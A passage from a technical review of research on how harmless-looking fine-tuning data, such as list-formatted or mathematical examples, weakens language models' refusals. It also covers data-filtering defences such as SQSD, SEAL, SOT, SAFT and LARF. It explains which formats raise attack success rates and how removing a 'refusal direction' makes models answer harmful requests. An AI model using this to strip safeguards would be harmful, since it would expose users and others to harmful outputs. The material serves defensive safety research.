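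The model solved 18.4 per cent of GSM8K test problems before fine-tuning, 21.0 per cent after training on 100 random problems, and 19.2 per cent after training on the safer set, the 100 problems with the lowest gradient scores. The 1.8-point difference between the two fine-tuned models is about the size of the variation between runs. Choosing the safer set may have reduced accuracy very little, but training on 100 random problems had not improved it much either.

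### Lists, bullet points and mathematics

The text of the selected examples looks harmless. The Alpaca examples ranked highest by hidden state all had answers written as lists or bullet points, such as tips for saving money or staying motivated. Of the 100 ranked highest by gradient, 45 asked for a list. When the references were about hate speech instead of illegal activities, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics or unit-conversion questions. About half of the top Dolly examples had answers that began as lists, including one on how to brew tea.

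He and colleagues tested whether these formats themselves weakened refusals. Fine-tuning on 100 random list examples from Alpaca gave an attack success rate of 39.4 per cent, and 100 mathematics examples gave 56.3 per cent, against 13.0 per cent for random examples of all kinds. A further test is more convincing, because requests for lists may also differ from other requests in content. The researchers took 100 random examples and rewrote only the responses as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. For this model, that change alone raised the rate from 13.0 to 55.5 per cent.

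One proposed explanation is that harmless lists and harmful answers have similar gradients. The average similarity to harmful gradients was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K problems and −0.04 for random examples. Similarity was therefore higher for the damaging formats than for ordinary examples, but it did not predict the amount of damage. Random GSM8K problems gave a rate of 41.0 per cent, about the same as lists, despite a much lower similarity.

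He and colleagues also suggest that lists change the opening of a response from an apology to a numbered first step, and the model then continues as it began. Guo, Chen and colleagues provide some support for this on newer models in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on 256 examples. Fine-tuning it on 100 examples from Alpaca then raised its attack success rate from zero to 85.7 per cent. Forcing each response to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the rate to 34.9 per cent without changing any parameters. For a version trained on about 10,000 extra safety examples, the phrase reduced the rate from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent. Much of the ability to refuse had survived fine-tuning, but the model no longer started its responses in a way that led to refusal.

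The test requests may partly explain the effect of lists. AdvBench includes requests for tutorials and step-by-step instructions, which a model would naturally answer with a list. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) varied the style of both the training data and the test requests. They rewrote each of 1,000 Alpaca instructions as a request for a list, as a request for a poem, and with no style wording. GPT-4o answered every version, and they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one version at a time.

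Training on any of these versions made attacks succeed more often, especially when the harmful requests had the same style as the training data. This was true of poems as well as lists. Training on lists weakened refusals the most overall, including refusals of requests in other styles, so matching styles cannot be the whole explanation. The original instructions, which mixed styles, weakened refusals the least.

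Other formats can weaken refusals more than lists do. In a larger experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained the same model on 10,000 examples in each of six styles and tested it on harmful requests in the matching style. Attack success rose by 28 points for lists and 57 points for legal documents. A filter that removed only lists would therefore miss other damaging examples and discard a format that users often want.

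### Outliers and the limits of removing them

A more general explanation is that unusual examples cause the damage. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign Samples Matter!* that outliers in benign datasets do disproportionate damage to a model's safety. If those examples caused nearly all of the damage, removing them would solve the problem.

Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Alpaca examples expected to be safest. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples raised the attack success rate from 6.2 to 76.2 per cent. The rate rose to 52.7 per cent with the 100 examples least similar to a harmful reference gradient, and to 66.7 per cent with the 100 ranked lowest by Guan and colleagues' method. Choosing examples therefore reduced the damage but left most of it. In the version of the model with about 10,000 extra safety examples, the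 set ranked lowest by Guan and colleagues' method did slightly more damage than a random one.

These figures are averages of only two runs, and they do not establish how well the two-sided score works. Guo and colleagues used only harmful references. In He and colleagues' experiments, that version of the score left many damaging examples at the bottom of the ranking.

How the model was trained mattered more than which examples were selected. With low-rank adapters instead of full fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 2.4 per cent after training on 100 random examples. This protection weakened with more data, and the rate was 44.8 per cent after 5,000 examples. Filtering may therefore have little damage to prevent when a developer trains adapters on a small dataset, and it may not be enough when every parameter is updated.

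### Scoring examples by the direction they move the model

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the small reference set with the results of whole training runs. They fine-tuned a model on 3,000 unsafe examples and called the resulting change in its parameters the danger direction. They obtained the safety direction by training on about 10,000 examples with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make preferred responses more probable than rejected ones.

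They then tracked the parameters of three models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7b-Chat, during fine-tuning on 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. In all six cases, the parameters moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Safety did not fall in proportion to this movement. When Qwen3-8B was trained on Dolly, the early, rapid movement lowered its average safety rating from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the rating fell below 1. A model may therefore appear to tolerate a dataset for a while and then quickly lose its refusals.

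Some of the movement along the danger direction may also come from supervised fine-tuning itself, regardless of the data. Wang and colleagues built the danger direction with supervised fine-tuning, the same method they used on Alpaca and Dolly, but built the safety direction with a different method. A control direction from supervised fine-tuning on refusals would help separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

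Their score, SQSD, estimates how far one training step on an example would pull the model in each direction:

SQSD(z) = Σₘ [cos(uₘ, dₘ) − cos(uₘ, sₘ)]

For each weight matrix m, uₘ is the change caused by a training step on example z, dₘ is the danger direction and sₘ is the safety direction. Suppose a model has two matrices. In the first, the change has a cosine of 0.08 with the danger direction and 0.01 with the safety direction, so the matrix contributes 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07. In the second, the cosines are −0.02 and 0.03, so the matrix contributes −0.02 − 0.03 = −0.05. The example's score is the sum, 0.02, which means that the step moves the model slightly towards danger.

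As in LESS, the cosine removes the effect of gradient size, which matters because short responses tend to have large gradients. The first token of a response is hard to predict, and so is the end of a very short one. For example, a four-token response with losses of 5, 1, 1 and 6 has an average loss of 3.25, while a 50-token response with one loss of 5 and the rest at 1 has an average of 1.08. When Wang and colleagues did not correct for gradient size, the top-ranked Dolly examples had responses of only about 12 tokens on average, and the ranking no longer predicted damage. The 1,000 shortest responses gave an attack success rate of just 1.8 per cent, so brevity alone did not explain the damage.

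The score describes a single step, so it depends on where that step starts. Wang and colleagues calculated the pull towards danger at a point partway through a trial fine-tuning run, when the model's safety was changing quickly. They calculated the pull towards safety at a different point, a short way along the safety direction.

The ranking was tested by training low-rank adapters on each of five sets of 1,000 examples, spaced from the highest scores to the lowest. The table shows the attack success rates for the highest- and lowest-scoring sets from Dolly, as judged by Llama Guard. If a scoring method works well, the rate should be high for the highest-scoring set and low for the lowest-scoring one. The reward model is an existing safety-rating model that scores each example from its text, without using the gradients of the model being trained.

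| Scoring method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, hidden state | 9.6% → 25.6% | 46.4% → 23.1% | 13.3% → 10.6% |
| He and colleagues, gradient | 3.5% → 15.6% | 56.6% → 16.9% | 22.4% → 11.8% |
| Reward model | 59.8% → 5.5% | 67.6% → 20.2% | 44.4% → 0.0% |
| SQSD, BeaverTails danger direction | 71.3% → 2.6% | 79.8% → 4.7% | 45.3% → 0.4% |

Both of the 2024 scores ranked the extremes backwards on Qwen3-8B. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the gradient score, because Wang and colleagues do not mention the limit of ten response tokens when they describe their version. Even so, developers should not assume that a ranking method tested on Llama-2 will work on a newer model.

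SQSD ranked all five sets correctly in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction, though this count overstates the method's reliability. Wang and colleagues normally started from the stage of training where safety was changing fastest, but in three of the 12 combinations they chose a lower-ranked stage because the first choice did not predict the damage consistently. A developer with a new dataset would not know which starting point gives the best ranking without training on several sets and measuring the results.

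The plain reward model came close to SQSD at the extremes of the ranking but was less reliable in the middle. Averaged over the three models and both datasets, its highest- and lowest-scoring sets differed by 43.8 points in attack success rate, against 49.9 points for SQSD. Part of its success may come from a few openly harmful entries, which He and colleagues removed before scoring but Wang and colleagues do not mention removing. If so, a text filter could identify some of the risky data with much less computation.

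SQSD needs a lot of preparation. Building the two directions and running the trial fine-tuning require training on well over 100,000 examples, counting repeats, compared with 50,000 for ten epochs on a pool of 5,000. Computing each candidate's gradients adds to this. The method makes more sense if one set of scores can be used for several models. The experiments measured only safety, so it is unclear how removing the high-scoring examples would affect the skills the models learned or their over-refusal.

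### How far the damage carries over to other models

The harm an example does depends partly on the model being trained. He and colleagues used Llama-2-7b-Chat's hidden states to select 100 Alpaca examples, then trained three other models on them. The examples were harmful to every model, but much less so outside the Llama-2 family. They raised attack success above the rate for random examples by 58 points on the original model, 43 on the larger Llama-2-13b-Chat, 31 on Llama-3-8B and 15 on Google's Gemma-7B. Gemma's smaller margin may also reflect the lower learning rate the researchers used for it.

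In Xiao and colleagues' larger experiment, the same data could affect models very differently. Training on 10,000 news-style examples raised attack success on news-style requests by 40 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 34 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but by less than 2 points for Gemma-3-12B. Training on legal documents raised attack success by 71, 57 and 44 points, respectively. Some data may therefore be dangerous for most models, and other data only for particular ones. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that the vulnerability of language models that take audio input also depends on the architecture of their audio encoder.

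SQSD rankings transferred well from small models to larger ones. Scores from Qwen3-8B separated a Dolly set that produced attack success rates of 55.1 per cent in Qwen3-14B and 28.9 per cent in Qwen3-32B from one that produced rates of 7.1 and 2.0 per cent. Developers could therefore score the data once and use the results for several model sizes.

Across model families, scores were more reliable for finding the most dangerous examples than for finding the safest. When Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B's scores to choose Dolly examples for Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring set gave an attack success rate of 79.6 per cent, almost the same as with Llama's own scores. The lowest-scoring set gave 28.0 per cent, compared with only 4.7 per cent when they used Llama's own scores. When they used Llama's scores to choose Alpaca examples for Qwen, however, the lowest-scoring set gave just 1.6 per cent.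 A developer could reasonably use another model's scores to find the worst examples, but should rescore the data with the model to be trained before treating the rest as safe.

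## Learning a weight for each task example

SQSD and the scores of He and colleagues estimate what a training step on one example would do. Another approach gives every task example a weight, trains on the weighted data, and adjusts the weights until the resulting model does well on safe examples. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for data that may contain harmful examples, such as files that customers upload to a fine-tuning service. BRIEF is by a different group.

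### Two nested problems

SEAL uses bilevel optimisation, which places one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is ordinary fine-tuning, except that each task example has a weight that sets how much it contributes to the loss. The outer problem is to choose weights that give the fine-tuned model a low loss on a separate set of safe examples. BRIEF also searches on two levels, but its outer level sets a single number rather than a weight for each task example.

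For N task examples z₁ … z_N and M safe examples s₁ … s_M, the two problems are:

inner: θ*(ω) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ(ω) ℓ(θ, zᵢ)

outer: choose ω to minimise (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(θ*(ω), sⱼ)

Here ω is a list of adjustable numbers, one per task example. The softmax function, σᵢ(ω) = exp(ωᵢ) / Σₖ exp(ωₖ), turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. This fixed total means the outer problem can't be solved trivially by giving every example zero weight.

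Solving these problems directly would mean fine-tuning the model again after every change in the weights. The standard mathematical shortcuts need second derivatives, which take too much memory for a large language model. Shen and colleagues instead turn the inner problem into a penalty:

minimise over ω and θ: (1 − γ) × safe loss + γ × (weighted task loss − lowest possible weighted task loss)

The difference in brackets measures how far the model falls short of the best possible fit to the weighted task data, and is zero when the inner problem is solved. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much this shortfall counts. The penalty allows the model and the weights to be updated together in one training run, using only ordinary gradients.

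### How the weights move

The full version of SEAL trains two copies of the model. One learns from the safe examples and the weighted task examples, and the other from the weighted task examples alone. If their parameters are θ and θ̂, the weights change after each step on a task example z as follows:

new ω = ω − α [ℓ(θ, z) − ℓ(θ̂, z)] ∇σ_z(ω)

The step size is α, and ∇σ_z(ω) is the direction that raises the weight of z fastest. If the first copy has the higher loss on z, learning the safe data has made z harder to fit. That suggests z conflicts with the safe data, so the weight of z falls.

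The table shows three invented examples over two passes. For simplicity, the losses stay the same and the weights change only at the end of each pass. The step size is 1 to make the changes in the weights visible, whereas Shen and colleagues used 0.005 with Llama-3.

| Task example | Loss after safe and task data | Loss after task data only | Gap | Weight at start | After one pass | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
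| A recipe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| A jokey history answer | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| How to break into a car | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Over a full pass, each ω changes by −α × weight × (gap − average gap). The average gap is 0.6 in the first pass, so ω rises by 0.2 for the recipe and 0.1 for the history answer, and falls by 0.3 for the car example. The history answer gains weight even though its gap is positive, because that gap is below average.

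Keeping a second copy of the model takes a lot of memory, so Shen and colleagues used a simplified version in their experiments. It assumes that a large enough model could fit every task example almost perfectly, which makes the second loss close to zero. The update then depends only on the first copy's loss, which can change the ranking. Suppose the history answer were a difficult proof with losses of 2.6 and 2.5. Its gap of 0.1 would keep it above the car example in the full version, but the simplified version would rank it last because 2.6 is the highest loss.

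The settings also affect the ranking. In the Llama-3 experiment, Shen and colleagues set γ to 0 in the first epoch and raised it by 0.03 in each of the next two. The model therefore learned almost entirely from the safe examples, and the ranking depended mainly on how well it predicted each task response. Odd or difficult responses can rank low under this rule, as well as harmful ones. The lowest-ranked examples included both encouragement for a user who wanted to train a dog to attack people and a harmless statement that the European University Association has its headquarters in Brussels.

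The whole procedure has four stages:

1. Align. Start with a model that has had safety training.
2. Train the ranker. Run the two-level procedure from that model to obtain a weight for each task example.
3. Select. Rank the examples by weight and keep the top p per cent.
4. Fine-tune. Train the aligned model on the selected examples in the ordinary way.

The weights serve only to rank the examples, and the final training treats all selected examples equally. *Antibody* (2026) notes that this approach requires a new ranker for each dataset and a choice of cutoff, and that the ranking stays fixed during fine-tuning. Its own method recalculates the weights for every batch.

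### Testing SEAL on mixed data

Shen and colleagues built their main task dataset from 90,000 examples in SlimOrca, a general instruction collection, and 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to provoke harmful responses. The safe set was another 112,000 SlimOrca examples. SEAL kept 80 per cent of the task data.

They measured win rates by having GPT-4 choose between each model's response and one from a model trained on the whole mixture. A win rate of 50 per cent means the two models are equally good. The prompts came from SlimOrca, from Anthropic's HH dialogues, which test both helpfulness and harmlessness, and from HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues introduced. One alternative, DSIR, selects examples whose words and short phrases resemble those of the safe set. Another, SafeInstr, keeps the whole dataset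 and adds safety examples equal to 2 or 3 per cent of its size.

| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: HH / SlimOrca / HEx-PHI | Merlinite-7B: HH / SlimOrca / HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 50.8 / 50.8 / 56.3 | 60.0 / 55.0 / 50.0 |
| DSIR | 57.6 / 55.8 / 54.0 | 62.3 / 53.0 / 56.4 |
| SafeInstr | 58.0 / 54.2 / 64.5 | 64.4 / 53.6 / 62.9 |
| SEAL | 60.2 / 53.9 / 69.3 | 76.7 / 55.8 / 61.5 |
| SEAL with SafeInstr | 67.2 / 53.9 / 77.3 | 76.4 / 53.8 / 64.9 |

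Averaged over the three tests, SEAL's win rate was 8.5 points higher than random selection's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 9.7 points higher on Merlinite-7B, a model derived from Mistral-7B. These averages include task performance; on the harmful instructions alone, the gains were 13.0 and 11.5 points. On Merlinite, adding a few safety examples was about as effective as filtering, and combining the two gave the best HEx-PHI results on both models.

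A win rate measures how often GPT-4 preferred one response to another, and it can prefer one refusal to another, so these figures can't be converted into attack success rates. The experiments also didn't test separately for over-refusal.

The design also made the harmful examples fairly easy to find. The useful task examples came from the same source as the safe set. The harmful ones came from a different source and made up about 20 per cent of the mixture, the same share that SEAL removed. A developer would rarely know that share in advance. A developer who already had 112,000 trusted examples of the same kind might reasonably train on those and leave out the doubtful data.

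A second experiment used no openly harmful data. The task data was 49,900 examples from OpenOrca, the larger collection behind SlimOrca, and the safe set was the same number from a cleaned version of Alpaca. Shen and colleagues kept 90 per cent of the task data and trained Llama-2-7b-Chat. On HEx-PHI, SEAL had a win rate of 52.6 per cent and random selection had 53.5. This is no evidence that SEAL can find harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals. The choice of safe set may partly explain the result. Training on Alpaca can itself weaken refusals, so a low loss on Alpaca is not good evidence that a model still refuses.

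### Training the ranker on a smaller model

A developer can train the ranker on one model and use its ranking to fine-tune another. Shen and colleagues did this in the main Merlinite experiment, training the ranker on Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. They also tried training it on Pythia-2.8B. The table gives running times on an A6000 graphics processor and the gains in win rate over training on all the data. The safety gain is the average for HH and HEx-PHI.

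| Data used to train Merlinite-7B | Ranker training | Fine-tuning | Safety gain | Task gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL 80%, Phi-3-mini ranker | 20 hours | 13 hours | 19.1 | 5.8 |
| SEAL 80%, Pythia ranker | 14 hours | 13 hours | 15.7 | 4.8 |
| Random 80% | none | 13 hours | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| SEAL 20%, Phi-3-mini ranker | 20 hours | 3 hours | 14.2 | 3.3 |
| SEAL 20%, Pythia ranker | 14 hours | 3 hours | 14.5 | 4.7 |
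| Random 20% | none | 3 hours | 15.2 | 2.9 |
| All examples | none | 16 hours | 0 | 0 |

At 80 per cent, selecting data with either small model's ranking made Merlinite much safer than random selection did. The rankings evidently carry over to Merlinite, but the comparison didn't include a ranker trained on Merlinite itself, so it can't show how much is lost in the transfer.

At 20 per cent of the data, random selection had a slightly larger safety gain than SEAL and took 3 hours in total, compared with 17 or 23 for SEAL. A random fifth of the data contains about a fifth of the harmful examples, and the model trains for fewer steps. The ranker still slightly improved task performance, but a developer who can accept a small training set may get most of the safety benefit without one.

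Selecting 80 per cent of the data with the Phi-3-mini ranker and then training on it took 33 hours, about twice as long as training on all the data. Each later run on the same selection would save 3 hours, so it would take seven runs to make up the time spent on the ranker. The ranker is easier to justify as a safety measure than as a way to save time.

### When the weight piles up on a few examples

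In *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), one of whom also worked on SEAL, examine when learning weights should beat training on the safe and task data together. They assume that some parameter setting fits every task example perfectly, and that some task examples, but not all, are compatible with the lowest possible loss on the safe set. Under these assumptions, the best solution puts all the weight on the compatible examples, while training on both datasets together also uses the rest. Their proof that gradient steps can reach such a solution covers only a one-layer transformer.

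The theory does not specify how to divide the weight among the compatible examples. Under its assumptions, giving all the weight to one of them would be optimal. This is a problem for SEAL, which needs to rank the whole dataset reliably.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, found that SEAL's weight does concentrate on a small share of examples in practice. When they trained its ranker on the SlimOrca and red-teaming mixture with a Llama-3.1 model, the top 5 per cent of examples had 42 per cent of the total weight. Most of the others had weights near zero, which makes their order unreliable. The update contributes to this concentration because it changes each weight in proportion to its current value, so a weight that has fallen close to zero barely changes again.

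Their remedy adds a penalty for uneven weights to the outer objective. It reduced the share of the top 5 per cent to 13 per cent. They then compared the methods on 25,000 medical question-and-answer pairs, including 5,000 whose answers a language model had rated as high-risk. The safe set was 25,000 answers that clinicians had reviewed. Each method kept 80 per cent of the candidates, and a language model judged the trained models' responses to patients. The table shows the share of responses it rated safe.

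| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 57.3% | 79.8% |
| Random 80% | 62.9% | 81.8% |
| LESS | 63.1% | 82.0% |
| SEAL | 64.7% | 82.6% |
| SEAL with more even weights | 69.3% | 85.6% |

The original SEAL was only 1.8 and 0.9 points safer than random selection, even with a large and carefully checked safe set. Making the weights more even improved safety considerably more and gave slightly higher medical performance than SEAL on both models. Shi and colleagues used a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be noise.

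### Optimal transport

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) introduces Safety Optimal Transport (SOT), which sets the weights without training a model. SOT compares the task data as a whole with two reference sets, one safe and one harmful.

Optimal transport measures how far apart two collections are by the lowest cost of turning one into the other. Each item in the first collection holds some weight, and each item in the second needs some. Moving weight costs the amount moved multiplied by the distance. Suppose there are two task examples, A and B, two safe references that each need a weight of 0.5, and one harmful reference that needs a weight of 1. The distances are:

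| | Safe reference 1 | Safe reference 2 | Harmful reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If A and B each have a weight of 0.5, the plan with the smallest average distance sends A's weight to the first safe reference and B's to the second. That average is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. Raising A's weight to 0.8 and lowering B's to 0.2 increases it to 0.33, because some of A's weight must now go to the second reference, which is closer to B. Every reference has to receive its share, so examples near just one of them can't take all the weight.

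SOT chooses the weights w to stay near the safe set and far from the harmful one:

minimise over w: (1 − λ) OT(task data, safe set) − λ OT(task data, harmful set)

OT is the transport cost, and λ sets the balance between the pull towards safety and the push away from harm. In the example, moving from equal weights to a weight of 0.8 on A raises the transport cost to the harmful reference from 0.50 to 0.68. With λ = 0.5, as in the experiments, this change lowers the objective from −0.10 to −0.175. The push away from harm causes the shift in weight from B to A, since the pull towards safety alone would have kept the weights equal.

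The distance between two examples is one minus the cosine similarity of their hidden states, which He and colleagues also used for scoring. SOT computes these hidden states once, with the aligned model, and then adjusts the weights over 250 rounds. Each round uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast approximate method that spreads the transported weight slightly more evenly than the exact solution would.

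SOT then keeps the K examples with the highest weights and, unlike SEAL, also uses the weights in fine-tuning. The training loss is Σᵢ wᵢ′ ℓ(θ, zᵢ), where wᵢ′ are the weights of the selected examples, rescaled to add up to 1.

### SOT against SEAL

The SOT experiments used task datasets of 5,000 examples, with 10 per cent taken from Anthropic's red-teaming data. The safe set was 50 examples from the same source as the task data. The harmful set was 5,000 examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of responses labelled safe or unsafe. Every selection method kept 4,000 examples.

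The harmful score in the table is the percentage of responses that DeepSeek-V3 judged harmful on 1,000 unseen red-teaming prompts. The second figure in each cell is a helpfulness rating from 1 to 5, also given by a language model.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, SlimOrca | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, SlimOrca | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 42.6% / 3.76 | 40.3% / 3.95 | 64.9% / 3.63 | 66.5% / 3.89 |
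| Random | 36.0% / 3.75 | 48.2% / 4.10 | 63.5% / 3.54 | 66.5% / 3.91 |
| AlpaGasus | 35.2% / 3.77 | 7.5% / 4.10 | 23.2% / 3.40 | 27.8% / 3.99 |
| DSIR | 23.5% / 3.81 | 7.6% / 4.11 | 16.8% / 3.48 | 24.2% / 3.12 |
| SEAL | 36.1% / 3.79 | 39.2% / 4.11 | 65.1% / 3.63 | 65.4% / 3.94 |
| SOT | 19.7% / 3.90 | 7.4% / 4.11 | 16.6% / 3.56 | 23.1% / 4.12 |

SOT had the lowest harmful score in all four cases, while SEAL was often no better than random selection. On a set of legal questions, SOT scored 10.5 per cent and SEAL scored 30.7 per cent.

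This was a hard test for SEAL, which had only 50 safe examples to learn from, compared with 112,000 in its own main experiment. SOT had the same 50 safe examples plus 5,000 harmful ones. A version of SOT without the push is a fairer comparison because it used only the 50 safe examples. On Llama-3.1-8B and SlimOrca, it reduced the harmful score to 22.4 per cent, compared with 36.1 per cent for SEAL. SOT seems to make better use of a very small safe set, but might not keep that advantage if both methods had thousands of safe examples.

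Simpler filters came close to SOT in several cases. DSIR, which only counts words and short phrases, took five seconds and nearly matched SOT's harmful scores on Qwen3-8B. However, it was weaker on task performance. Qwen3-8B's helpfulness on GSM8K fell to 3.12 with DSIR, and Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to classify news articles, reached 75.7 per cent accuracy with DSIR and 85.9 per cent with SOT. SOT's main advantage over DSIR may be that it keeps more of the useful data.

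Most of SOT's safety gain came from discarding examples. On SlimOrca, discarding examples without weighted training gave a harmful score of 20.5 per cent, close to the full method's 19.7. Weighted training without discarding gave 37.7. Selection took about 11 minutes and reduced fine-tuning from 38 minutes to 34, so a single run took about 7 minutes longer with SOT.

### What the safe set has to represent

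Both methods depend on a safe set that represents the behaviour the developer wants to keep. In a test of SOT, replacing the 50 task examples with general safe responses from BeaverTails raised the harmful score from 19.7 to 54.3 per cent, which is worse than with no selection. One likely reason is that many of those responses discuss dangerous subjects, so the red-teaming examples lie close to them. Using a different harmful set made almost no difference.

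In the main experiments with both methods, "safe" mostly meant typical of the task. This definition works well for finding text from another source, but it could fail on the examples that He and colleagues identified. If a user's dataset contains many harmless lists, a sample of 50 will probably include some, and SOT will tend to keep the lists even if they weaken refusals. SEAL has the same problem when its safe set contains no refusals, because the outer loss then doesn't measure whether the model still refuses. A legitimate dataset on poisons might instead lose useful examples. *Two to Tango* (2026) proposes choosing the safe references together with the task examples instead of fixing them in advance.

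Both methods also assume that removing individual examples can prevent most of the damage. The weights depend on the rest of the dataset, since SEAL trains on all the weighted examples and SOT compares whole collections, but each method still ranks the examples and removes the lowest-ranked ones. That can't solve the problem if nearly every example does some harm, as Guo and colleagues' results on Alpaca suggest.

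A single weight may also be too coarse when only part of an example is harmful, so *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) scores each token separately. Xiao and colleagues point out that a low weight discards a useful question along with its bad answer. They keep such questions, have the current model write new answers, and weight those answers by how well they match the safe set.

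## Filtering task data by the model's internal activations

A model's activations, or hidden states, can help find task examples that weaken refusals. Reading them takes little compute because it requires one forward pass and no gradients. The hidden-state score of He and colleagues used only the last layer and only harmful references. Later filters choose the layer by experiment, and most compare each example with refusals as well as harmful answers.

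### How a direction can stand for refusal

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers. For each token, every layer takes in a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations, adds an update to it and passes the result on. Each list is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. If refusals tend to lie in one region of that space and compliant answers in another, researchers can find the direction between the two regions by averaging the activations of each group and subtracting one average from the other. The projection of a new text is the inner product of its activations with this direction, scaled to length 1, and it measures how far along the direction the text lies.

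A direction found in this way can control behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), removing the refusal direction from the activations at every layer made chat models answer harmful requests they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

### SAFT: looking for the odd examples out

SAFT, the first filter of this kind, detects openly harmful examples hidden in task data. In *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Choi, Du and Li (2024) subtract the average activation from each example's activation and find the direction along which the examples vary most. They score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, expecting harmful examples to lie unusually far from the centre. If three examples have projections of 0.5, −1 and 4, their scores are 0.25, 1 and 16, and the filter removes the third. The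 method needs labels for only 100 examples, to set the cutoff and the number of directions used.

Choi and colleagues tested SAFT on 3,000 BeaverTails examples, a quarter of them harmful. After training on all 3,000, Llama-2-7b-Chat gave harmful responses to 39.9 per cent of test prompts. Filtering the data with SAFT reduced this to 28.8 per cent, while removing the same number of examples at random reduced it to 37.9 per cent. The quality of answers to harmless questions hardly changed.

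The detector was not very accurate. In a test where 30 per cent of the data was harmful, it caught 59 per cent of the harmful examples, and nearly half of the examples it flagged were labelled benign. Even so, training on the filtered data gave a slightly lower harmful score (29.6 per cent) than training only on examples labelled benign (32.0 per cent). Choi and colleagues think this suggests that some examples labelled benign also do damage.

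However, the method does not ensure that the direction of greatest variation corresponds to harm. In a dataset with no openly harmful text, that direction might separate long answers from short ones, or code from prose.

### LARF: finding the layer that controls refusals

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, use labelled references instead. Their method, LARF, first searches for the layer with the most influence on refusals. It takes 110 harmless instructions that contain alarming verbs, such as "kill time", and counts how many the model refuses when one layer's weights are 10 or 20 per cent larger, and again when they are smaller by the same amount:

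sensitivity = (refusals with the layer strengthened − refusals with it weakened) / size of the change

Suppose a model refuses 60 of the instructions when a layer is strengthened by 10 per cent and 23 when it is weakened by 10 per cent. The layer's sensitivity is then (60 − 23) / 0.1 = 370. Li and colleagues obtained this score for layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, the highest in that model. They also chose layer 13 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 18 for Qwen2.5-7B.

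The references are 100 harmful requests from 20 categories, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. LARF reads the activation at the final token of each one and averages the two groups separately. It then scores a task example z by comparing its activation h(z) with both averages:

score(z) = cos(h(z), harmful average) − cos(h(z), refusal average)

To test the ranking, Li and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on the 1,000 highest- or lowest-scoring examples. For Llama-3.1-8B and the Alpaca dataset, training on the highest-scoring set gave an attack success rate of 39.0 per cent on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, as judged by Llama Guard. A random set gave 18.5 per cent and the lowest-scoring set gave zero. The gradient score of He and colleagues separated the extremes much less well, with 12.5 per cent for its highest-scoring set and 3.0 per cent for its lowest. The comparison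 with SEAL is uninformative because the paper lists identical rates for SEAL's highest- and lowest-ranked sets in every test.

Developers are more likely to remove a fraction of a dataset than to train on its extremes. Li and colleagues therefore drew 10,000 examples from each of three specialist datasets and removed 2,000 of each 10,000, either at random or by LARF score. Each cell in the table gives the change in attack success rate, then the change in task accuracy, from random removal to LARF. They measured attack success on DirectHarm4, another set of harmful requests, and counted a response as a success only if GPT-4o gave it the worst rating.

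| Task data | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder (code) | 28.0 → 22.0; 53.1 → 53.1 | 14.5 → 10.3; 62.5 → 62.8 | 37.5 → 31.5; 72.0 → 72.6 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 29.3 → 28.8; 76.5 → 76.8 | 11.0 → 10.3; 76.5 → 76.8 | 25.8 → 20.5; 75.7 → 75.2 |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 18.8 → 18.0; 21.2 → 21.3 | 14.5 → 14.5; 28.4 → 29.0 | 26.3 → 25.5; 36.8 → 36.7 |

LARF barely reduced accuracy, but it improved safety by an average of only 2.7 percentage points, and by close to zero for mathematics. The adapters in this experiment changed fewer of the model's weights than those in the ranking test, so there may have been less damage to prevent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering alone can't fully preserve a model's safety.

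### DataShield: measuring the shift towards compliance

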